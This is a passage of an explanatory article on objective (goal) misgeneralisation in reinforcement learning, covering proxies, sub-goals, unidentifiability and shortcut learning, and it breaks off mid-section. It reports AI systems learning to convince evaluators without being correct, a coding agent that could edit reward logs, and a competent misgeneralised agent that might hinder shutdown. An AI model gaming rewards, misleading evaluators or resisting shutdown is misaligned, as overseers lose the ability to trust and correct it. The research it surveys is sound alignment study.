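# Proxy sub-goals and objective misgeneralisation in complex environments

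## What does it mean for a trained agent to pursue the wrong objective?

Objective misgeneralisation occurs when an artificial agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the objective its designers trained it on. Most of the literature calls it goal misgeneralisation. Unlike the better-known problem of a badly written reward, it can happen even when the designers rewarded exactly the right thing. It is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend.

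Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a general reason to expect a trained agent to pursue the wrong objective. A complex environment contains many possible goals that correlate with the intended one, and some of them are easier to learn.

### Learning from reward

Most of the research concerns reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In a small video game from experiments by Langosco and colleagues, the agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. Touching a key adds it to the agent's inventory, and touching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens but none for collecting keys.

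The game runs in steps. The state at each step consists of the maze layout, the agent's position, the remaining keys and chests, and the keys in the inventory. The agent sees the screen and takes an action, such as moving left, and the game returns a reward, which is zero unless a chest has just opened. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has seen into its next action. In these experiments, the policy is a neural network. During training, the agent plays the game repeatedly for 200 million steps while an algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

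Many agents also learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a given state. The value of a state is the expected sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one future step and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later reward count for less. Langosco and colleagues set γ to 0.999, so the reward for a chest a hundred steps away counts for about 90% as much as the reward for one within reach. Picking up a key gives no reward, but it can raise the value of the agent's state because the agent is now likely to open a chest.

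When people deploy a trained policy, it may face situations that differ from those in training. This difference is called a distribution shift. The researchers created one on purpose in the maze game by training the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then testing it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The rules and the reward stayed the same. Keys were the bottleneck in the training mazes, so every key was worth fetching, but half the keys in the test mazes were useless. The agent still routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

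### Lost skill, wrong objective, wrong reward

An agent can do badly after a distribution shift because it stops functioning. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that showed both this failure and objective misgeneralisation, which makes the two unusually easy to compare. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles, in an order it did not know at the start. It gained reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each incorrect one. Training often included a partner bot that knew the order, and the agent learned to follow the bot.

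When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. It lacked capability robustness, the ability to act competently when circumstances differ from training.

Next they left the view unchanged and replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully round the obstacles and repeatedly incurred penalties. The agent could observe its past rewards, so it had evidence throughout that something had gone wrong. Nobody had ever rewarded it for following the bot. Training included a side task of predicting where the bot was, which may have made the bot more salient, but the reward itself was correct. This is objective misgeneralisation. The agent lacked objective robustness, the property of still pursuing the true objective when circumstances differ from training.

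A different problem, usually called reward misspecification or goal misspecification, arises when the reward is wrong from the start. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, reproduce an experiment with Atari games in which a reward model, a network trained on human feedback, supplied the reward in place of the game's own score. The experimenters froze the reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score rose according to the reward model but plummeted in the actual game. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar result with language systems, in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right without making them right more often.

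A misspecified reward, objective misgeneralisation and a loss of competence can be told apart by how the agent behaves in a new situation and how it scores there on its training reward. With a misspecified reward, the agent scores well because it is doing what the reward encourages. In objective misgeneralisation, it scores badly but is visibly good at something else. An agent that has lost its competence scores badly and is not good at anything else. Only objective misgeneralisation involves an objective that failed to carry over from training. It can happen even when the reward is correct. For example, an agent rewarded only for reaching a coin learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been. Misspecification and misgeneralisation can also occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the possibility that designers specify a goal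 imperfectly and the system then generalises badly from it.

When an agent pursues the wrong objective, competence can add to the damage. In the sphere world, an agent that stood still or wandered at random would usually have finished with a reward of 0 or 1, while the one that followed the anti-expert finished far below zero. Before anyone had run these experiments, Mikulik (2019) argued in *2-D Robustness* that robustness has two axes, capability and objective, and that more of the first is good only if the second increases with it. For some systems, people might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong objective, because a sufficiently capable agent could, for example, hinder attempts to shut it down. This preference doesn't hold for every system, since a driving system that becomes confused at speed is also dangerous. But the harm it causes is accidental,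 so greater skill doesn't make the system more effective at causing it.

### Reading an objective off behaviour

Saying that the agent in the maze "wants" keys needs some justification, because nobody has found an explicit instruction to collect keys among the millions of numbers in its network. Langosco and colleagues instead refer to a behavioural objective, the objective that best predicts what the agent does. In the 2021 version of their paper, they explained the idea using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance.

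In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how a person might predict a chess computer's moves. Calculating them from the physics of its circuits is hopeless in practice. Someone who knew the program could work through its instructions, but the best programs were already too complex for that, even for their designers. The remaining option is to treat the machine as a rational player, which means assuming it has certain goals and information, working out the best move, and expecting it to make that move. People predict animals the same way. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, they expect it to run to the cheese.

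On Dennett's account, calling a computer an intentional system means that ascribing beliefs and desires to it is a good way to explain and predict its behaviour, not that it "really" has them. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay that applies Dennett's later work to AI safety, notes that even a thermostat fits this strategy in a minimal way, and that the structure of a bacterium or an ant may reflect its environment only implicitly. So whether some inner part of a system encodes its objective is a further empirical question. Shah and colleagues' definition of misgeneralisation likewise requires neither an internal representation of a goal nor a desire to pursue it.

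Any behaviour, even a brick's, can be described as perfect pursuit of some objective. If that were enough to give an agent an objective, no agent could be incompetent at pursuing its own, and we couldn't distinguish lost skill from a wrong objective. Langosco and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. In the first, the path came from an *agent* optimising some reward. In the second, it came from a *device*, a fixed policy that optimises nothing. They calculate the probability of the observed path under each explanation, averaging over the possible rewards or devices according to how plausible each was beforehand. On their definition, a policy misgeneralises if its reward in the new environment is low and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation.

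An invented case shows the arithmetic. The agent passes five forks. At each, one corridor leads to a spare key it cannot use and the other to a chest it could open with keys it already holds. A common model makes the probability of a path proportional to e raised to the reward along it. If a key is worth 1 to a key-seeker and a chest is worth 1 to a chest-seeker, the key-seeker takes the key corridor with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73, and the chest-seeker with probability 0.27. Let the only device be one that turns at random. Now suppose the agent picks the key corridor all five times:

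- a key-seeker does this with probability 0.73⁵, about 0.21
- a chest-seeker does it with probability 0.27⁵, about 0.0014
- the random device does it with probability 0.5⁵, about 0.03

With equal prior weight on the two objectives, the agent explanation gives about 0.105, more than three times the figure for the device explanation. Within the agent explanation, key-seeking has a posterior probability above 99%. The agent's reward is also low because it has opened no chests, so both conditions hold.

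The answer depends on which rewards and devices the observer considers. One could also say that the agent lacks a skill because it never learned to tell when it had enough keys. Shah and colleagues therefore also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they provisionally take to mean that a little further tuning would produce the intended behaviour. If it would not, they count the case as a failure of capability. The boundary remains blurry, and an objective inferred from behaviour in one set of situations may mispredict behaviour in the next. Describing the agent by such an objective is still useful when "collects keys" predicts its path and "opens chests" does not.

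### How the terms developed

The terms for this problem changed several times between 2018 and 2022. In 2018 Leike and colleagues used "reward-result gap" for the difference between the reward an agent receives and the reward it seems to be optimising, as inferred from its behaviour by inverse reinforcement learning. The term also covered agents that had merely trained badly or explored too little. Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, separated objective robustness from capability robustness. He reserved the narrower term "inner alignment" for systems that search internally, guided by an objective of their own. Koch, Langosco and their co-authors called their 2021 results "objective robustness failures", then adopted "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues for the 2022 version. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026)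 still uses that name and examines how to predict, from an agent's training history, which goal it will pursue in a new environment.

### Proxies and sub-goals

A proxy is any quantity or event that accompanies the true objective in training but may not do so elsewhere. Suppose a torch hung beside every chest in the training mazes. Torches don't help to open chests, but an agent that headed for torches would do well until someone moved the torches. A sub-goal is more closely connected to the objective because it helps to achieve it. For example, picking up a key is a sub-goal of opening a chest.

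A sub-goal becomes a proxy when an agent pursues it for its own sake. An agent that fetches keys because it needs them, and stops when it has enough, is doing what its designers want. If it keeps fetching keys after that, collecting keys has become a proxy. The two policies may have looked nearly the same during training, because keys were scarce and the agent almost always had a use for another one.

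Shah and colleagues built a game in which an agent's own success could cause a distribution shift. The agent gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Shields earned no points, but a shield destroyed the monster that ran into it. Monsters were almost always present in the 25-step training episodes, so agents learned to concentrate on shields. In 200-step test episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields at the expense of apples.

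A distinguishing situation is one in which the proxy and the true objective require different behaviour. Examples are a maze with more keys than are needed to open its chests, and the apple field after the last monster has gone.

### The argument

Langosco and colleagues use human evolution to illustrate that "complex environments are rife with proxies and sub-goals" of a challenging goal. Many of these are simpler to optimise than the goal itself or denser, meaning that they give reward more often along the way. They conclude that rewarding an objective does not guarantee that the trained system will pursue it, and that in complex tasks it may be very hard to predict what the system will pursue instead. Their argument depends on four premises.

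1. **Proxies are plentiful.** A complex environment contains many events and quantities that go along with the true objective during training.
2. **Many are easier to learn.** They may pay out more often, or rest on simpler features that suit the network's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.
3. **Training does not rule them out.** An agent that pursues the proxy earns as much reward in training as one that pursues the true objective, or almost as much. If one training maze in a thousand is a distinguishing situation, and the proxy costs the agent one chest there, its average loss is a thousandth of a chest per maze. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) contains a formal proof that training which approximately maximises average reward is vulnerable when such situations are rare enough.
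4. **They come apart in use.** After deployment the agent meets situations in which the proxy and the true objective call for different behaviour.

Training must also be varied enough to give the agent skills that survive the distribution shift, since otherwise it stops acting competently. Langosco and colleagues consider both this condition and the existence of proxies that later diverge from the true objective to be weak requirements. Almost every real-world problem demands varied training, and complex environments contain many proxies. But they state explicitly that these conditions are not sufficient. The outcome depends mostly on whether the network and training method favour the proxy when the true objective would also fit the data.

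How often this failure occurs in practice is an empirical question, and the early evidence was thin. The 2021 version of their paper acknowledges that the experiments show the failure exists but do not prove that it will occur in problems of interest. Shah and colleagues likewise note that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens unprompted. As late as January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found little evidence that it was a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI systems.

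## Where do proxies and sub-goals come from in a complex environment?

Things that occur together throughout training usually do so for a causal reason. For example, keys go with open chests because keys open chests. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sorts proxies by their causal link to the true objective. The paper concerns networks that search for plans that score best on an internal objective, which programmers cannot set directly. The sorting works just as well for a behavioural objective, because it depends only on how events in the environment cause one another.

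### Causes, effects and shared causes

A task can be drawn as a graph in which each node is something that can vary, such as the number of keys held or chests opened, and an arrow runs from each node to whatever it increases. The agent's proxy goal is one node and the true objective is another. Hubinger and colleagues argue that for an agent to do well in training while pursuing a proxy, some node X must increase both. If X is the proxy itself, the proxy is a cause of the true objective. If X is the true objective, the proxy is one of its effects. If X is something else, the proxy and the true objective share a cause.

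Their example of a proxy that causes the true objective is a cleaning robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. Sweeping a dusty floor cleans it, so the robot scores well in training. If it starts with ten dusty rooms, it can sweep each one only once, which leaves all ten clean. Once deployed, it can also scatter the dust back over a floor and sweep it again. Each sweep still cleans the floor, but the robot can now sweep one room a thousand times and never reach the other nine.

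Another robot's goal is to have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. This proxy is an effect of the true objective, because cleaning the floor puts dust in the machine. The floor was the easiest source of dust in training, so the robot cleaned it well. Then the robot comes across a potted plant. Vacuuming the floor would still collect dust, but vacuuming up the soil is quicker and does nothing to clean the floor.

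A goal and its proxy can have a shared cause. In their mazes, every door is red and the agent earns reward for reaching a door, so walking up to a door also brings the agent to something red. If someone paints the doors blue and adds other red objects, walking up to a door no longer does both. The agent that ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin was in the same position, because running right had always brought it to both.

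Correlation without such a link isn't enough. Suppose that mazes with bright backgrounds happened to contain more chests. Brightness would predict reward, but an agent can't brighten a maze, so pursuing brightness would earn it nothing. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, uses a similar graph to work out which motivations training will strengthen. In one example, a coding agent earns reward for passing tests, and the system also records the reward in log files. Suppose the agent's goal is a high number in the log. If its best option is to pass the tests, it earns reward and training strengthens the goal. If it can edit the file instead, doing so earns it no extra reward. Whether a proxy survives training therefore depends partly on what the agent can do during training. An agent that gains access to the log files only after training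 is in a similar position to the robot that meets its first potted plant.

### Two meanings of "instrumental"

Hubinger and colleagues call the sweeping robot "side-effect aligned", because clean floors are a side effect of what it pursues. The dust-collecting robot is "instrumentally aligned", because it cleans floors as a means to its own goal. Being aligned in either sense doesn't guarantee good behaviour after training, since both robots do well in training and go wrong later.

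The word "instrumental" can cause confusion here because it more often describes the sub-goal. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) lists the key-collecting agent under "instrumental goals" because keys are useful only for opening chests. In the scheme of Hubinger and colleagues, an agent that pursues a sub-goal for its own sake is side-effect aligned, like the sweeping robot. The key-collecting agent is therefore side-effect aligned, since it pursues keys and keys help to open chests. An instrumentally aligned agent in that game would open chests for the sake of something that follows, such as a sound they made on opening.

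The comparison with sweeping is imperfect because sweeping cleans a floor without any further action, whereas a key opens nothing until the agent touches a chest. An agent that collected keys but avoided chests would earn no reward. Koch and colleagues describe the learned objective as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests".

Sub-goals and effects of the objective fail in different circumstances. A sub-goal stops serving the objective when the agent gets more of it than the objective can use, as with spare keys, or when the agent can produce more of it by undoing the objective, as with scattered dust. An effect of the objective stops being a good proxy when an easier way to produce it becomes available. Testers should therefore give a key-collector surplus keys and offer a dust-collector shortcuts.

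### Counting proxies in a long task

Finding a diamond in the video game Minecraft is a standard test for agents. Experienced players take 20 minutes on average, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, according to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) describes a version with 12 milestones: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and finally the diamond.

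A rough count of what goes along with success might run like this:

- 11 required steps, one for each item before the diamond
- 5 pieces of equipment to use: three pickaxes, the crafting table and the furnace
- 4 places to be: among trees, at bare stone, near iron ore and deep underground
- 4 visual cues: the look of bark, stone, iron ore and diamond ore
- 3 signs of progress: the variety of items carried, the depth reached and the amount of rock dug out

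That makes 27 candidate proxies. If the diamond lay in the open a few steps away, there would be perhaps two, its location and its colour. Someone else could divide up the game differently and get 15 or 60, but the count would still grow with the task, because each extra step tends to bring its own item, place and appearance. Hubinger and colleagues make the same general claim, that more complex environments offer more potential proxies. They add that proxies save more computation in these environments, which affects how easy they are to learn.

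Most of the 27 would make poor goals on their own, though. An agent that only wanted logs would keep cutting down trees until the game ended. Collecting keys was almost enough in the maze game because a key was one step away from the reward. In a chain of twelve items, an agent that pursued only one early sub-goal would find no diamonds, and training would select against it. Longer tasks contain more sub-goals, but each is a worse substitute for the whole objective.

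Sub-goals can still survive as parts of what *The behavioral selection model* calls a "kludge", a mixture of motivations that together earn high reward, some of them active only in certain contexts. A Minecraft agent might seek logs when it has none, cobblestone once it has a wooden pickaxe, and depth once it has an iron one. Each motivation has to correlate with reward only in its own context, so many more candidates qualify. Twenty-seven proxies can form 351 pairs and 2,925 triples, most of them useless. The essay also gives a reason to doubt that training will produce highly piecemeal mixtures. They do badly in new training situations that none of their parts cover, so varied training should favour more general motivations. But the essay also calls it plausible that actual training is not varied enough to have this effect.

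Steps in a long task can also conflict. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes an agent rewarded for every item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The fastest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down after making the wooden pickaxe and leave the crafting table behind, but the agent needs a crafting table to make the stone pickaxe. An agent that pursued only fast cobblestone would miss that later reward, so training on this task can distinguish the proxy from the full objective. For many other proxies, training includes no such situation.

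### Objectives that training cannot separate

Training of this kind judges an agent by what it does. Hubinger and colleagues put this in two lines, for an agent that plans perfectly for its own objective:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ is the set of numbers in the network, π_θ is the resulting policy, O_base is the true objective, O_mesa is the agent's own objective, and E is the average over training situations. The first line means that training selects the network whose policy scores best on the true objective. The second means that the agent follows the policy that is best for its own objective. O_mesa doesn't appear in the first line, so two networks with different objectives get the same score if they behave identically throughout training.

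This problem is called unidentifiability. In the mazes with red doors, no observation favours "reach a door" over "reach something red", and adding more mazes of the same kind wouldn't change that.

In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends only on the lamp. An agent that wants to press the button and an agent that wants the lamp to be on will both press as often as they can. The training data show that the reward arrives ten seconds after the press, so a careful observer could work out that it comes from the lamp, but selecting agents by their behaviour does not use this information.

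One way to use it is to train part of the system to predict the reward, then have a built-in planner act on the predictions. If the predictor placed the reward at the moment of the press, it would be ten seconds early, and training would correct the error. This solves the lamp problem but not the door problem, because a learned prediction can still go wrong in situations unlike those in training, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge.

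The agent in Koch and colleagues' coin experiment ignores coins, which its designers did not want. It made no mistake about its evidence, because its training never contained the distinction it missed, so blaming it may seem unfair. Koch and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the missing distinction is what makes the problem hard.

Researchers who suspect that an agent has learned a particular proxy can test it in situations where the proxy conflicts with the true objective. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* did this by scoring trained agents on a known proxy in such levels. The proxy score was not used in training. Agents that scored poorly on the true reward tended to score well on the proxy, which suggests that they had kept their skills.

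### Inferring rewards from behaviour

The same difficulty had already come up in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer watches an agent and tries to work out what it values. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished two forms of it. The harmless form, representational unidentifiability, arises when two sets of rewards differ only in their units. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so no experiment can tell them apart. The serious form, experimental unidentifiability, arises when two different sets of preferences happen to produce the same behaviour in the environment the observer has chosen.

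Their example resembles the problem of sub-goals. An agent on a grid always takes the shortest path to square x, and passes through square y when a shortest path allows it. The agent may value only x, or it may also value y, but less. An observer can't tell which until someone moves the walls. In one new layout, the agent's behaviour shows that y is rewarding too. In another, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

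If the observer can rearrange the environment without limit, the number of experiments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error. To find the best state, the observer offers the agent choices between pairs of states, halving the list of candidates each time. The observer finds the worst state the same way. Then, for all the other states at once, the observer offers a choice between staying put and a gamble between the best and worst states, adjusting the odds each time to halve the remaining uncertainty. With 1,000 states and an error of a thousandth of the range, each of the three searches takes about ten experiments, for a total of about thirty.

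Real observers have less freedom. Amin and Singh also simulated an observer who could only build walls on a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 on some square.

Koch and colleagues compare the trained agent to this observer because many reward functions fit the agent's history of actions and rewards. Varying the environment should therefore help in training too, and Hubinger and colleagues expect the two problems to have similar solutions. The comparison is limited because Amin and Singh's observer has a complete list of states and watches an agent that behaves optimally. Designers of an agent for a complex environment have neither advantage, and they can't deliberately build a situation to distinguish the intended goal from a proxy they haven't thought of.

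### A lemma from 2026

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument from unidentifiability into a short proof. Their main interest is in training AI systems to report honestly what they believe, but the lemma covers any objective. Call the true objective U and the proxy V. The lemma has three assumptions:

1. **Ambiguity.** Under every set of conditions used in training, the policies that are best for U are exactly the policies that are best for V.
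2. **Divergence.** Under some other possible conditions, every policy that is best for V does very badly by U.
3. **Indifference.** As far as the developers know, their training method may produce any agent that behaves optimally for U throughout training.

An agent that behaves optimally for V everywhere also behaves optimally for U throughout training (by ambiguity), so the method may produce it (by indifference). Under some new conditions, this agent performs very badly on U while remaining fully competent at V (by divergence), which is objective misgeneralisation.

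One of their examples is an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct, using a human engineer's labels, which all happen to be right. "Give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" are both optimal in training, but they lead to different labels for code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to notice. The engineer's label is an effect of whether the code is correct, so in causal terms this agent resembles the dust-collecting robot.

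The lemma doesn't need some of the technical conditions behind the paper's other theorems, such as the condition that the agent's decision affects only its own score. But its conclusion depends almost entirely on its three assumptions. Ambiguity has to be exact, which fits the red doors better than the keys, because a key-collector already wastes some effort in training whenever it fetches a key it can't use. Indifference is the more questionable assumption, because real training methods have inductive biases, and the lemma wouldn't apply to a method that reliably favoured U. The lemma also doesn't give a probability for "may produce".

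### The same training, different proxies

Hubinger and colleagues infer that most agents that do well in training will have the wrong objective, because so many wrong objectives are compatible with doing well. Critics dispute whether counting possible goals can show this. Even if it can, the count doesn't identify which proxy an agent will learn.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) showed that the goal an agent learns can depend on its random seed. Langosco and colleagues had trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents went for the gem, apparently preferring colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training levels.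 Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents chose it, while others still chose the gem.

A screen makes yellow by combining red and green light, so an agent can learn to spot a yellow line through either colour channel, and both work equally well in training. An agent that relies on the green channel will tend to head for a green line, which can look like a preference for shape. When the researchers retrained the agents on plain black backgrounds and made them choose between a red line and a green one, the agents split roughly evenly.

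An agent's choice between the red and green lines accounted for only about half of the variation in how strongly it preferred the gem. The researchers also note that real images rarely contain such pure colours. Next they trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again changing only the seed. Exactly one of them remained highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

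## Why can a sub-goal be easier to learn than the objective it serves?

In 2021, Koch and colleagues expected agents to learn proxies that are easier than the true objective, and gave four reasons a proxy might be easier. The proxy may be simpler, or denser, meaning that it gives reward more often along the way. The true objective may also be hard to predict without the proxy, or the network may have too little capacity to learn the true objective. In the 2022 version of the paper, Langosco and colleagues list only simplicity and density.

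Simplicity is the explanation with the most evidence, though nearly all of it comes from image classifiers, not agents. Density alone can't explain why an agent collects keys.

### Shortcuts in image classifiers

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use "shortcut" for a rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. In their smallest demonstration, a network learned to tell stars from moons. Every star in the training pictures was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, but it learned to use location. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than random guessing.

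The same thing happens with real images. Some networks identify cows partly by the grass around them and fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Another network detected pneumonia well in X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on, but badly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and its predictions relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

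How easy a sub-goal is to learn depends on the learner. The star-and-moon network was fully connected, so it could assign a separate weight to every pixel position. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image, could not have taken that shortcut. They trace inductive bias to the architecture, the training data, the optimisation method and the loss function, which is the measure of error that training reduces. The usual loss function for classifiers encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor.

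### Easy to extract versus reliable

A model might rely on a feature because it is easy to extract or because it predicts the label well, and in ordinary photographs these two properties are hard to separate. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built artificial data in which they could set each property independently. Every example contained two hidden numbers. The sign of the first, the core feature, matched the correct label 90% of the time, and the sign of the second, the shortcut, matched it at most that often. The researchers mixed both into an input of 100 numbers and made the shortcut easier to extract by scaling up its contribution.

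An ideal classifier would weigh the two features by reliability alone, but the trained networks relied too heavily on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they could favour the shortcut even when it was less reliable.

For a simplified case, Hermann and colleagues also derived how the two properties trade off. They considered a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of unit that passes on positive signals and blocks negative ones. Such a network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product

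a × μ

where a is how strongly the feature appears in the input and μ measures its reliability. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of about 1.04. The less reliable feature therefore gains the upper hand once it is about 1.24 times as strong. The derivation uses several approximations, so the exact figure matters less than the direction. A purely linear network shows no such effect.

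In images, a cue can be strong simply because it is large. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours each hinted at the label, and a standard image network relied more on the larger shape's colour even when it was the worse guide. With photographs of birds, shrinking the visible background or removing its colour made networks better at recognising birds against misleading scenery. In the coin game from the earlier experiments, the coin is a small object on a busy screen, and an agent can head right without detecting it. That could be why agents learned to head right, although these classifier experiments can't establish it.

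Reliability and ease of extraction may also be connected. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), which uses its own measure of availability, found that shortcuts were more available when they correlated more closely with the true label. If the same holds for agents, that is a reason to worry most about proxies that almost always agree with the true objective, because they would be easier to learn as well as harder to notice.

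### How much data it takes to drop a shortcut

A simple rule doesn't win forever if it keeps making mistakes. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a problem of sending a message. Someone wants to transmit the labels of N training examples in as few bits as possible. They first send a rule, then whatever extra information the receiver needs where the rule predicts badly. Leaving out the part that is the same for every rule, the total cost is

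L + N × D

where L is the length of the rule in bits and D is the average number of extra bits per example. A shortcut has a small L and a larger D. The cheapest choice switches from the shortcut to the better rule at

N* = (L_better − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_better)

Suppose the shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.2 bits per example, while the better rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes none. The learner switches to the better rule after 900 / 0.2 = 4,500 examples. If the situations that expose the shortcut are rarer, so that it wastes only 0.002 bits per example on average, the switch happens after 450,000 examples. If the shortcut never fails in training, it wastes no bits, and no amount of data causes a switch.

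A proxy that is simpler than the objective has an early advantage in training, and the advantage lasts when situations that distinguish the two are rare. Marty and colleagues make "easier to learn" less vague by estimating a rule's length from how quickly a network learns it. On this measure, a simple rule is one that a network can learn from few examples.

Researchers tested the theory on pictures of handwritten digits, where the task was to judge whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour gave a simple but unreliable hint. For each version of the task, they calculated how much data should make the network switch features, then trained networks on different amounts to see when they switched. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched gradually, though, whereas the theory predicts a sudden jump.

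A bias towards simplicity favours the true objective when the proxy is the more complicated of the two. In another version of the same experiments, each picture carried a watermark from a large set of patterns, and a network that memorised the patterns could predict the label better than from the digit alone. The watermarks were the unreliable feature, but they were complicated. With a moderate amount of data, networks relied mostly on the digit's shape, but with more data they switched to the watermarks.

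So whether simplicity favours a sub-goal depends on the case. In the maze game, "go to keys, and to chests now and then" is arguably a shorter rule than "fetch keys only while there are chests left to use them on". In Minecraft, "get a diamond" seems no harder to state than "get an iron pickaxe", so simplicity would be a poor explanation if an agent came to pursue pickaxes for their own sake.

### What happens after the shortcut is learned

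Networks learn by gradients, small corrections that each training example contributes in proportion to the network's error on it. According to *Gradient Starvation* (2020), when a network learns one feature faster than the rest, the examples it can handle with that feature produce almost no error, so they contribute almost nothing to learning other features. In a demonstration with two features, shifting the data points slightly allowed the network to separate the classes using the first feature alone, and it then ignored the second. Longer training, different optimisers and several standard methods for preventing overfitting did not change this.

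The same process can also work against the shortcut. If 999 of 1,000 examples fit the shortcut and one contradicts it, an undecided network starts with an error of 0.5 on each, so the exception supplies a thousandth of the training signal. Once the network follows the shortcut with 99.9% confidence, its error on each of the 999 is 0.001, which adds up to 0.999. Its error on the exception is also 0.999, so that one example now supplies half of the training signal.

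*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that capable networks eventually overcome a simplicity bias this way. In gradient starvation, learning stalls at the shortcut because the data contains no exceptions to it, whereas a few exceptions can end up dominating learning.

Exceptions are also harder to learn from reward than from labels. A classifier is given the correct label for its exception, but an agent that collects a useless key isn't told that it should have gone to the chest. It finds out only if it sometimes tries the chest first and does better.

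### Does a larger network help?

A network that is too small to represent the true objective can at best learn an approximation to it, so Koch and colleagues' point about capacity is sound. But evidence from classifiers suggests that limited capacity is not the main problem, so the continuing growth of networks may not solve misgeneralisation.

When Hermann and colleagues added layers without changing the data, the networks' excess reliance on the shortcut grew. Adding layers is a common way to increase a network's capacity, though depth and capacity aren't the same thing. Harshay Shah and co-workers ran a more extreme test in 2020, which *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes and extends. Each input joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class.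 The networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph didn't change them. Making the networks larger didn't help, nor did combining several of them or training them on deliberately disturbed inputs.

The newer work found that the most important components inside networks trained on this task generally do register the photograph. If so, the networks had enough capacity for the harder feature and represented it, but their answers still didn't depend on it.

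More capacity seems to matter when training contains some exceptions to the proxy, because a larger network can learn the more complicated rule that accounts for them. Marty and colleagues suggest that prior training on varied data has a similar effect, because a network that has already learned much of the structure has less to learn before it can use the better rule. If the proxy and the true objective always agree in training, a larger network gets no more evidence for the true objective than a small one does.

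### Reward along the way

Suppose an agent has to make 20 two-way choices correctly in a row and receives a reward only at the end. If it chooses at random, it succeeds about once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 attempts. Until it succeeds, it receives no reward, so it can't tell which failed attempts came close.

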